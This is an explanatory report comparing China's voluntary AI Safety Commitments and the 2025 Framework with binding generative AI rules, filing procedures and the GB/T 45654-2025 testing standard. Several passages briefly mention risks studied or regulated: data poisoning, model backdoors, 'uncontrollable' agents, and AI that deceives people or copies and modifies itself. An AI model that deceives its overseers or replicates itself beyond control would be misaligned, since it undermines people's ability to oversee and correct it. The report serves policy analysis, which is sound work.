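# China's AI Safety Commitments and its binding generative AI rules

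## What the companies promised in December 2024

The Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments ("the Commitments") are six voluntary promises about how Chinese companies build and run AI systems. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a Chinese industry body, issued them in December 2024, and seventeen companies initially signed, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, tell the public what their models can and cannot do, and study the risks of newer kinds of AI.

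Binding rules already covered some of what the companies promised. The Deep Synthesis Provisions, on technology that generates or alters text, images, audio and video, have been in force since January 2023. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services ("the Interim Measures") took effect on 15 August 2023. By the time of the signing, a company had to file with the internet regulator and carry out a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. A promise that repeats a legal duty adds little, because the regulator can already enforce the duty, but one that goes further depends on something else to hold the company to it.

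### Who wrote the promises and who enforces the rules

The AIIA is formally an industry association, but it has close ties to the state. Its secretariat sits at a state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), whose head, Yu Xiaohui, is also the AIIA's secretary-general. CAICT in turn answers to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of 2024 by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, credits CAICT with perhaps the largest public output on AI governance of any think tank of its kind. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance, states that CAICT researched and drafted the Commitments and released them through the AIIA, which means that a ministry's research institute wrote the text the companies present as self-regulation.

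Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that MIIT's backing gives the promises particular weight because industry initiatives in China usually follow government priorities.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, led the group of ministries, including MIIT, that issued the binding Interim Measures. It also polices online content and runs the filing systems for algorithms and generative AI. A company that launches a chatbot without filing must answer to the CAC. The Commitments give the CAC no role and set out no consequences for a company that neglects a promise.

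China governs AI through texts that differ greatly in legal force. The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. An October 2025 update to that law added language on AI risk monitoring, assessment and oversight, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Ministry-level rules, such as the Interim Measures, rank below laws and cannot contradict them, but they still bind companies.

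National standards marked GB/T are only recommended, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from one. GB/T 45654-2025, issued in April 2025, sets out basic security requirements for generative AI services and covers 31 categories of risk. Zhang and colleagues explain that it provides concrete criteria for the assessments the Interim Measures require. A regulator can therefore judge a company against the standard, and a company that ignores it takes a risk when it files.

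A "self-discipline" pledge such as the Commitments is outside this ranking. Companies sign it by choice, and breaking it is not in itself an offence. Pledges can still matter to the law, because officials sometimes build on them. Singer gives the example of AIIA working groups, led by CAICT officials in 2019 and 2020, that made recommendations and produced an industry self-discipline pledge. He says this work laid the groundwork for China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

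### The six promises

*Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), from the China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), ends with a list of its first 17 signatories. Six belong to the large internet and hardware groups: Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance, which signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI are younger companies that develop large language models, while SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and 4Paradigm are older AI companies. The other three are the security company 360, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary. Moonshot AI, which had a reasoning model comparable to DeepSeek's by early 2025, is not on the list. The English copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, translates some names literally, so DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax as "Xiyu".

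In the preamble, the companies accept the Commitments as their "code of conduct" and place themselves under "the oversight of all stakeholders". They do not say who those stakeholders are or how the oversight would work. The Commitments also set no deadlines, as Concordia AI pointed out soon after the signing.

In Commitment I, which covers organisation, each company promises to name a leader responsible for AI safety and security, set up specialised teams to assess risk, and manage risk from development through to deployment, with clear processes for finding and reducing it. An outsider could check most of this by asking for a name and an organisation chart. The commitment is looser on "safety risk baselines", the minimum level of safety a company sets for itself, because they must be "realistic" and the company decides what that means. The Chinese wording in the 2025 version is closer to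 "fitting actual needs", which leaves companies at least as much discretion. Signatories also promise "appropriate" safety measures when they release a model as open source, for anyone to download and modify, but the commitment doesn't specify which measures are appropriate. This promise is directly relevant to several signatories, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are known for such releases.

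In Commitment II, which has the firmest timing of the six, the companies promise to have specialists test their models before every release or update. The tests include red-teaming, which means attacking a model as a hostile user would. For large models, the companies promise to focus on general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, where Chinese companies hope to sell AI. This testing mostly addresses the risk that a model will fail its users. The commitment doesn't mention weapons or cyberattacks, and the companies don't promise to bring in outside testers, publish the results or hold back a model that does badly.

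Zhang and colleagues describe a wider promise that includes testing a model throughout its life and checking its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). They put phrases to that effect in quotation marks, but the published English text does not contain them. In that text, the companies promise testing only before a release or an update.

In Commitment III, which covers data security, the companies promise to write data protection policies, detect and deal with data poisoning (the planting of corrupt material in training data), encrypt operational data, and control who has access to it. They also promise to stop their models from leaking business secrets, private information or the databases that users upload. All of these measures protect data the companies already hold. The Commitments do not address whether the companies had the right to collect their training data.

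Commitment IV extends the same approach to the hardware and software on which AI systems run. Signatories promise to monitor these systems and run regular penetration tests, in which security staff try to break in to find weak points, but the commitment sets no interval for the tests. They also promise emergency procedures, clear lines of responsibility, and improvements after an incident. Finally, they promise to "identify and report" vulnerabilities, but the commitment doesn't specify to whom, so reporting to either the chief engineer or a government agency would satisfy it.

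In Commitment V, on transparency, the companies promise to disclose how they govern safety and to give clear information about what a model can do, where it applies and what its limits are. They also promise to inform the public of potential risks "through model documentation, service agreements, or others". They could therefore keep this promise with either a detailed technical report on a model's dangers or a paragraph deep in the terms of service.

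In Commitment VI, the most forward-looking of the Commitments, the signatories promise to assess security risks in agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision) and embodied intelligence (AI that controls robots and other machines). The risks they name are bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements". They also promise to share their findings with the public and develop AI that helps with society's most pressing problems. This is the only commitment that comes close to addressing the worry that people might lose control of an AI system, and it only commits the companies to studying the problem. A company could find an uncontrollable element in its own agent, publish a paper about it and still release the product without breaking the terms of Commitment VI.

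### The comparison with Seoul

The Commitments had a close forerunner in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies agreed to at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists only one Chinese company, Zhipu. MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI signed on 7 February 2025, so three of the seventeen companies behind the December Commitments have also signed the Seoul text.

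The Chinese commitments overlap heavily with the Seoul ones. Both texts commit companies to red-teaming, publishing information about capabilities and limitations, assigning clear internal responsibility for safety, and researching the risks of advanced AI. Singer found that some of the wording is identical, which he considers good reason to think that Seoul directly inspired the Chinese text. He sees a familiar pattern in which China first launches a domestic version of an international idea, in its own political language, and later converges with the international effort.

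The Chinese text goes further on ordinary security than the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Its promises on data and infrastructure are fuller, and its line on open-source releases has no counterpart in the Seoul document. The Seoul signatories made a narrower security promise, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from outside attackers and their own staff. The Chinese text does not mention weights, though protecting them would matter less for companies that publish theirs.

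The Chinese text lacks the central mechanism of the Seoul commitments. A company that signed in Seoul agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and check how close its models come to them. It also agreed to say in advance what it would do if a model reached a threshold. If no safeguard could bring the risk back below the threshold, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company was to publish all of this in a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

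Companies set their own limits under both the Seoul text and the Commitments, but Seoul signatories have to publish their thresholds and have said in advance what crossing them would mean. Signatories of the Commitments can keep their "realistic" baselines private and have promised nothing about models that fall short of them. The difference has been smaller in practice. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) called compliance with the Seoul text patchy worldwide and said that none of the Chinese companies that signed it had fulfilled it.

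Singer suggests that the thresholds may have been dropped for economic reasons. The Chinese government wants AI to drive growth, and after its crackdown on technology companies in the Covid years it wants to show that it is not overregulating them. Red lines could look too restrictive. They were already a familiar idea in China by the end of 2024. Scientists from China and other countries had agreed on five of them in Beijing that March, including autonomous replication and help with weapons development, and Zhipu had accepted thresholds in Seoul two months later. The omission therefore looks deliberate, especially if CAICT worked from the Seoul text, but this does not establish that economic worries were the motive.

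### The 2025 Framework and its signatories

A revised text, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) ("the 2025 Framework"), appeared on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities and research institutes that includes CAICT. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that CnAISDA exists mainly to represent China in international discussions of AI and shows few signs of taking on domestic work such as testing models.

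The first five promises did not change, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). A new seventh promise, which fits CnAISDA's diplomatic purpose, covers international dialogue on safety, the exchange of experience in managing risk, and public education about AI.

The sixth promise changed most. It now extends beyond research to preventing the abuse of AI "in high-risk scenarios". The 2025 Framework does not define those scenarios, though Yu Xiaohui hinted at them at the same session by warning about the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some of the most specific language of 2024 is gone, as agents, embodied intelligence, bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" appear in neither the Chinese nor the English version of the new text. The sixth promise now concerns people who misuse AI and no longer covers the possibility that a system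 itself might become uncontrollable.

In July 2026 the China Internet Association released a separate self-regulatory pact on how AI agents handle personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Volcano Engine were among the first signatories.

Accounts conflict on which companies signed what in 2025. Elmgren and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from a "second round of commitments". Zhang and colleagues report that five companies outside the original seventeen signed the updated text. In January 2026, however, CAICT counted 22 signatories to the December 2024 Commitments and mentioned the 2025 Framework separately, without giving a number of signatories for it.

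CAICT's version is the most convincing. Concordia AI found five new names on the website that CAICT and the AIIA had launched for the Commitments: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. They bring the total from 17 to 22, so they are very probably the five that Zhang and colleagues meant, and they joined the original text. The 2025 Framework was published without a list of companies. The "we" in its promises refers to the members of CnAISDA, which are research bodies.

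A reader's comment under the article by Elmgren and colleagues makes a similar objection more bluntly. The commenter says that the 2025 text is merely the AIIA's plan for follow-up work, that no company had yet signed it, and that DeepSeek was among the companies that had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original promises. The commenter is probably right about the signatures, since CAICT's announcement of the 2025 Framework speaks of working with "signing companies" to put it into practice, which sounds like a next step. But "work plan" poorly describes a text that consists of promises and contains no tasks or dates. DeepSeek's absence from a list that nobody seems to have published is weak evidence that it has backed away. Its name is still on the December 2024 text. That six-point text, which includes the line about uncontrollable agents, is the one CAICT counted 22 companies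 as having signed.

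## What the law requires of a generative AI service

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China has the same legal duties whether or not it signed the Commitments. Most of these duties come from the Interim Measures, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. Regulators had not revised them by December 2026, and the CAC still cites them as the basis of its filing system.

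### When the rules start to apply

The Interim Measures do not apply to the company while it is only building the chatbot. Article 2 covers services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. The company can therefore train a model, test it and give it to its own staff without filing anything under these rules, however capable the model is. Regulators added this exemption after public comments on an earlier draft, according to *平衡与发展* (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023), a commentary by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun.

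The line between private and public use is less clear than Article 2 suggests. Two other Han Kun lawyers, Xie and Zhao (2023), discuss unclear cases in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, an analysis of the filing and assessment duties. A trial version may count as public once it has enough testers. Selling only to businesses doesn't guarantee an exemption either, because a business customer might use the model to answer questions from the public. A company that puts its own interface on somebody else's model can also be a provider, and Article 22 expressly includes those who offer a model through an API (a connection that lets other software use it). The rules also apply to foreign services that reach the Chinese public. If one breaks them, Article 20 directs the CAC to have other bodies take "technical measures", which in practice can mean blocking the service.

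The heavier duties apply only if the service also has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity" (the public opinion trigger). The Interim Measures use this phrase without defining it. The closest thing to a definition is in Article 2 of the 2018 security assessment rules, issued by the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security. Article 2 lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short video, live streaming and similar services, along with any other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or can move people to take part in a particular activity.

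A chatbot that talks to one user at a time does not fit that list well, but Xie and Zhao advise reading the trigger broadly. In their experience, a service may meet it just by being open to an unspecified public or by letting users post or comment. The company in the example should therefore assume that its chatbot qualifies.

### Two filings and a security assessment

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a service that meets the trigger to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. In practice, the provider must also complete a separate generative AI filing, which Article 17 doesn't mention by name. People often confuse these procedures, partly because both filings are called *bei'an* in Chinese.

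The CAC's oldest AI register is the one for algorithm filings. It comes from the algorithm recommendation rules, in force since March 2022, which cover systems that rank, select or generate online content. Under Article 24 of those rules, a provider subject to the filing duty must enter its details in the CAC's online system within ten working days of starting its service. It submits its name, the form of the service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. Article 19 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions extends the duty to services that generate or alter media and to the companies that supply them with the technology. A model developer and the firm that builds an app on its model may therefore both have to file.

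Article 25 gives the regulator thirty working days to process an algorithm filing. Xie and Zhao found in 2023 that it usually took two to three months, because officials asked for more material. They describe the self-assessment report as fairly substantial, covering the company's organisation, internal rules and safeguards. The filing is still a notification, because Article 24 allows a company to file when its service is already running.

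The company carries out the security assessment itself and is responsible for the result. Under Article 3 of the 2018 rules, it must do one when it launches a service that meets the trigger, and again if new technology or a jump in user numbers significantly changes the service's influence on public opinion. It must also reassess if the spread of illegal content exposes weak safeguards, or if the CAC's local offices or the police demand it in writing. The CAC and the police issued the rules together, but Xie and Zhao report that companies submit these assessments through a police website.

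A service may also need other assessments. Article 15 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires one for tools that generate or edit faces, voices and other biometric information, or scenes that may involve national security or the national image. MIIT has its own assessment system for new telecoms and internet services. Xie and Zhao could not say in 2023 whether regulators would ever merge these systems.

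Generative AI filing determines whether the chatbot can launch. The company applies through its local cyberspace office, and the filing is completed at the CAC in Beijing. The main part of the application is a safety assessment with test results. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) is an English copy of TC260-003, the document that first set out this assessment in detail. Under section 4, providers are to carry out the assessment when they file and submit the report.

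A company that builds its chatbot on another provider's filed model can follow an easier procedure, registering with the local cyberspace office instead of making its own national filing. The underlying model must have been through the full procedure, and section 6 of TC260-003 barred providers from building on a third party's model that had not.

The two registers have grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported 748 filed services at the end of 2025, up from 302 a year earlier, and 435 registrations. The CAC's latest notice on the registers, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), lists 1,245 filed services and 955 registrations as of 31 October 2026. Registrations more than doubled in ten months, so much of the growth comes from companies building on models already filed with the CAC. A company with a live chatbot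 must prominently show the model's name and its filing or registration number in the product or on its details page.

None of this is formally a licence, but for a public chatbot the generative AI filing works much like one. Article 23 of the Interim Measures requires a permit only where another law or regulation already demands one, and Duan and colleagues found no such requirement for generative AI itself in 2023. Still, a company that launches without the filing risks an order to suspend the service, and distributors may refuse the product before any official acts. Xie and Zhao report that the operator of a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, because they lacked the permits needed to operate in China. A company may even be worse off than under a true licensing law, because the Interim Measures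 set no deadline for deciding on a filing and no grounds for refusing it.

### What the company has to test

The safety assessment currently uses GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended standard in force since 1 November 2025. It builds on TC260-003, which the same national cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. Ten of the seventeen original signatories of the Commitments, or companies in their groups, helped draft the current standard, which their own products have to meet. These include Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and MiniMax.

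Annex A of the standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, violence or pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, sex, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, leaking trade secrets |
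| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harming health, reputation or privacy |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or infrastructure |

The company starts by building a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. These minimums account for 1,130 questions, and the company can distribute the rest as it likes. It should update the bank every month. The standard sets the size and coverage of the bank but not the difficulty of the questions, so a company has some room to write easy ones.

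Testers then draw at least 1,000 questions at random and judge the model's answers by hand. They draw at least another 1,000 for an automated check, using keywords or a classification model. An answer passes if it contains none of the 31 risks, and at least 90% must pass in each test. The answers must be the model's raw output, so the company cannot reach 90% by filtering out bad answers before users see them.

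Testers use two smaller question banks, of at least 500 questions each, to check when the model refuses to answer. One contains questions it should refuse, and the other questions it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The questions it should answer cover China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects. A chatbot that avoids politics altogether would therefore fail this test, so it has to discuss these subjects acceptably.

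The standard also covers training data. A company should not use a website or dataset if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering the data, the company checks at least 4,000 items of each type by hand, and 96% of these must be clean. It also checks at least 10% of the data automatically, and 98% of that must be clean.

The 90% pass rate and the 5% limit on data sources are in the body of the standard, while the sizes of the banks and samples, the refusal rates and the 96% and 98% thresholds are in Annex B, which is for reference only. Even so, few companies are likely to treat the annex's figures as optional when they file. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the standard by a research centre at Georgetown University, says in its introduction that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete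 so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

GB/T 45654-2025 keeps the minimum question bank sizes from TC260-003 but leaves out its paragraph on long-term risks. That paragraph, in Section 4, told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but it attached no tests to any of these. GB/T 45654-2025 adds regular checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that change how a model behaves) and rules for models that run on phones and other devices. None of its 31 risks covers a model's ability to deceive people or copy itself, and none mentions weapons, though an answer that helped somebody make a weapon could still fail under a broad heading such as endangering national security.

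### Duties after launch

After filing, the company must still meet its duties under the Interim Measures for as long as the service runs. The standard also calls for a new safety assessment if the company makes an important update to the model.

Article 7 requires companies to get their training data and any underlying model from lawful sources. They must respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal basis for using personal information, and take effective measures to improve the quality of their data. The stricter draft of April 2023 would have made them guarantee that their data was true, accurate, objective and diverse, which no developer of a large language model could have done. When people label the data, Article 8 requires companies to set clear rules, train the labelers and spot-check their work.

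Article 11 bars the company from collecting personal information it does not need and from illegally keeping or sharing inputs that identify a user. The company must also handle requests to see, correct or delete personal information. The standard adds that users should be able to stop the company from training on their conversations, through a setting no more than four clicks from the main screen.

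The labelling duty has grown most since 2023. Article 12 of the Interim Measures refers to the Deep Synthesis Provisions, and the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, now give the details. Article 4 of the labelling measures requires labels that people can see or hear. For a chatbot, a clear notice on the chat screen is enough. Article 5 requires a second label in the metadata of generated files, containing the provider's name or code and a reference number. Article 9 lets users request content without the visible or audible label, but the provider must first make the user responsible for labelling it and then keep a record for at least six months.

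If the chatbot produces illegal content, Article 14 requires the company to stop it, remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities. The April 2023 draft gave companies three months to retrain the model to prevent a repeat, but the final text sets no deadline. If a user does something illegal with the chatbot, the company must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records and report the matter to the authorities. Article 15 requires the company to provide an easy way to complain and publish a time limit for its replies.

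Regulators can learn the most about a company's internal workings through an inspection under Article 19. The company must explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work, and must provide technical help and data if asked. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, so the public learns little from these inspections.

A company has further duties if its chatbot acts as a friend or partner. Rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), they cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The rules exclude customer service bots, work assistants and study tools unless these do the same. Providers may not aim to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or make them dependent. Providers must tell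 users that they are talking to an AI, and remind them with a pop-up or similar notice if they show signs of overuse.

China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reported that two signatories, ByteDance and Alibaba, were switching off the custom agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps by 15 July. Doubao's notice to users mentioned only product adjustments, but these rules took effect on the same date. The withdrawal may not be permanent across the industry, since the CAC's filings for September and October 2026 include one human-like service.

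### Penalties and pending changes

The Interim Measures contain no fines of their own. *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023), a commentary by the accounting firm PwC, notes that regulators removed fines from the draft, along with the power to permanently end a service. Under Article 21, officials penalise breaches using other laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Where those laws have no penalty for a breach, officials can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Some breaches can also lead to police penalties or prosecution.

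Fines under the other laws can be large. Article 66 of the Personal Information Protection Law allows up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious violations. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, raised its top fine to 10 million yuan for the most serious cases. Its new language on AI, in Article 20, directs only the state to act, so it adds no duty for the chatbot company. A company that only skips a filing is more likely to face a correction order or a suspension than a fine on this scale. For a consumer chatbot with strong competitors, a suspension could cost more than such a fine.

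Recent enforcement has focused on content the public sees. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reported that enforcement intensified during the year, driven by the labelling requirements and new sector-specific rules. In February, the CAC acted against false information spread without an AI label, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree.

More rules are likely. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) cites an official of the China Internet Network Information Center who said that Chinese authorities had issued about 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025. In July 2026 the CAC published a new draft revision of the Measures for Internet Information Services, which date from 2000. Yicai's news summary, *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026), describes a new section on AI-based services that covers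 labelling and the response to larger AI safety risks. CCTV News's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) reports that the draft also repeats the duty to assess services that meet the public opinion trigger and would create a blacklist for serious offenders. Companies on that list could lose the right to offer internet information services. The Measures are an administrative regulation, which ranks above the ministry rules that now contain most of the chatbot company's duties.

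## Which promises go beyond the law

A company that meets all of these legal duties has already kept much of the Commitments. How much the promises add to the law depends on what counts as going beyond it.

### The test

A promise goes beyond the law if it covers actions, systems, times or audiences that no binding rule covers. Restating a legal duty in stronger words doesn't count. A promise might, for example, require a company to publish something it could lawfully keep private, apply to a model the public never uses, require a test before a small update years after filing, or require the company to tell the public something the law only makes it tell the regulator.

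China has no single AI law. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* explains that the binding requirements are spread across laws, regulations and mandatory national standards, so a promise missing from the Interim Measures may still be required elsewhere. GB/T 45654-2025 is only a recommended standard, so a promise that matches only that standard still goes beyond the law. In practice, such a promise adds little for a public chatbot, because the company needs the standard's test results to file, but a company whose model never needs a filing doesn't have that reason to meet the standard.

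A recent set of rules changes several verdicts. In April 2026, MIIT and nine other agencies published trial measures on ethics review for AI research and development ("the AI Ethics Measures"). According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, Article 2 covers work in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development. Unlike the Interim Measures, it doesn't exempt work that stays inside a company.

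The table compares each promise with the law as it stands in December 2026. The clauses in the third column are from GB/T 45654-2025.

| Promise | Nearest binding duty | Nearest clause of the standard | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Safety leader and teams, risk management, own baselines, open-source safeguards | Algorithm recommendation rules, Art. 7; AI Ethics Measures, Arts. 9 and 12 | 5.3 and 5.4 | Mostly restates; extends on baselines and open-source releases |
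| II. Expert testing before every release or update | Interim Measures, Arts. 4 and 17; 2018 security assessment rules, Art. 3 | 5.2 and 5.4 | Extends |
| III. Protection of training and operational data | Interim Measures, Arts. 7 and 11; Data Security Law, Art. 27; Personal Information Protection Law, Art. 51 | 5.1 and 5.3 | Mostly restates |
| IV. Secure infrastructure and incident response | Cybersecurity Law, Arts. 23 and 27 | 5.1, 5.5 and 6.6 | Mostly restates |
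| V. Disclosure of safety practices, capabilities, limits and risks | Interim Measures, Arts. 10 and 19 | 6.2 | Extends |
| VI. Research on agents and other frontier systems, shared with the public | AI Ethics Measures, Arts. 12 and 15 | None | Extends on risk assessment; no counterpart for publishing research |

### Promises that mostly repeat the law

Commitment III, on data, adds very little to existing law. Article 51 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires companies to control staff access to personal information and to use safeguards such as encryption. Article 27 of the Data Security Law requires management systems and technical protection for data more generally.

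The promise to detect data poisoning goes slightly further than Article 7 of the Interim Measures, which requires effective steps to improve the quality of training data but doesn't mention deliberate tampering. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre under the CAC, as saying that China still lacked routine professional testing for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

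On infrastructure, the law is stricter than Commitment IV about reporting. Article 27 of the Cybersecurity Law, as renumbered in January 2026, requires network operators to report incidents to the authorities, while Commitment IV doesn't specify who receives its reports. Article 27 also requires an emergency plan and prompt action on vulnerabilities, and Article 23 requires operators to protect their systems and put a named person in charge of security. The companies' main addition is regular penetration testing, which neither article mentions.

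Commitment I, which creates teams specifically for AI safety, overlaps with existing rules. Since 2022, Article 7 of the algorithm recommendation rules has required providers to have systems for reviewing algorithms, assessing security and responding to incidents, with enough specialist staff for the size of the service. The AI Ethics Measures add an ethics committee, which must have its own staff and funding and be able to work independently. Under Article 12, a project leader must give the committee a risk assessment and an emergency plan. The committee can reject the project or later suspend it, a power that Commitment I doesn't give to anyone.

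IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that the July 2026 rules on human-like AI add requirements for risk assessment, ethics review, and security management throughout a product's life cycle. Much of Commitment I is therefore now law for AI companions.

The remaining promises cover safety baselines and safeguards for open-source releases. No binding rule requires a company to set an overall minimum level of safety for its models, so the baseline promise goes beyond the law. It adds little, though, because each company chooses its own baseline. The open-source promise is vague, but it applies where the law requires the least.

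### Promises that go further

Commitment II goes beyond the law mainly in its timing. The 2018 rules require a new security assessment only after certain events, but the companies promised expert testing before every release or update.

The promise also covers more than the binding assessments do. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires effective steps to make generated content more accurate and reliable, but it doesn't prescribe a test. The standard does, and according to CSET's translation, it covers medical, counselling and financial answers. Testing a chatbot's medical answers therefore goes beyond the binding rules but not beyond the standard. Commitment II also names education and law, which are not among the standard's examples, and neither the rules nor the standard requires a separate test of general reasoning or decision-making.

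The standard also has a partial counterpart to red-teaming, a safety question bank, which it defines as questions capable of making the model produce risky output. These questions can catch known problems, but a specialist who changes tactics after each answer may find others.

Commitment V calls for companies to publish how they manage safety internally, which Articles 10 and 19 of the Interim Measures and the standard do not require. Article 10 requires a provider to publish who its service is for and how it should be used. The standard also calls for public information about the service's limitations and a summary of the models it uses. Article 19 gives regulators, but not the public, access to much more.

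When the companies signed, Commitment VI had hardly any specific counterpart in law, although general rules on ethics review had existed since 2023. Article 15 of the AI Ethics Measures now requires reviewers to examine whether a project guards against bias and discrimination, whether the system can cope with extreme situations, and whether users can control it and intervene. These questions closely match the "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements" that the companies promised to study.

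Some projects need a second review by outside experts. 中国电子报 lists three kinds: human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; algorithms that can mobilise or guide public opinion; and highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks. The expert review can be waived if the activity already has regulatory approval in the relevant area, according to CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026). These reviews cover a company's own projects, and the company has no general duty to publish the findings, so the promise to share research with the public still goes beyond the law.

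### Four hard cases

The Interim Measures exempt a strong model that a company trains and uses only internally, perhaps to write code. The general laws on data and networks still apply, and the AI Ethics Measures may as well. But the project leader has to apply for an ethics review, so the review depends largely on somebody inside the company recognising the risk.

Commitments I, III and IV cover a model that a company uses only in-house, since they aren't limited to public services. Commitment II applies less clearly because it requires tests before a "release or update", and in-house use may not count as a release. Neither the law nor the commitments clearly require the company to test for dangerous capabilities before its staff start using the model.

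The promises add the most to the law when a developer publishes a model's weights but offers no public service in China. The Interim Measures probably don't cover that developer, because it supplies a model for others to run and doesn't provide generated content to the public. Article 22, which defines a provider, mentions APIs but not downloads. Anyone who builds a public chatbot on the weights is still a provider.

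This reading is open to some doubt. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, note in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that the Deep Synthesis Provisions also require filings from "technical supporters" that meet the public opinion trigger. A regulator might try to apply that term to the developer of an open model, though that would be odd for a government that favours open source. Zhang and colleagues cite an article in *Science*, with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, that describes open-source exemptions as a prominent part of China's regulatory framework.

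Commitment II clearly applies to open weights, because publishing them is a release. The developer has also promised appropriate safeguards under Commitment I and information about risks under Commitment V. But once the weights are public, other people can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't repair every copy. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), guidance from the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), lists both problems. Neither the binding rules nor the Commitments specify when a model would be too dangerous to publish.

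It is harder to tell which rules apply to an agent sold only to businesses. The Interim Measures may not apply unless a customer uses the agent to serve the public, although the supplier could still have to file as a technical supporter. If the agent makes highly autonomous decisions in a setting such as a factory or hospital, its development may need the expert ethics review. The CAC, MIIT and China's main planning agency issued a policy on agents in May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes it as the first systematic Chinese treatment of agents as a separate subject of governance. However, it is a policy document and doesn't create a filing system for agents.

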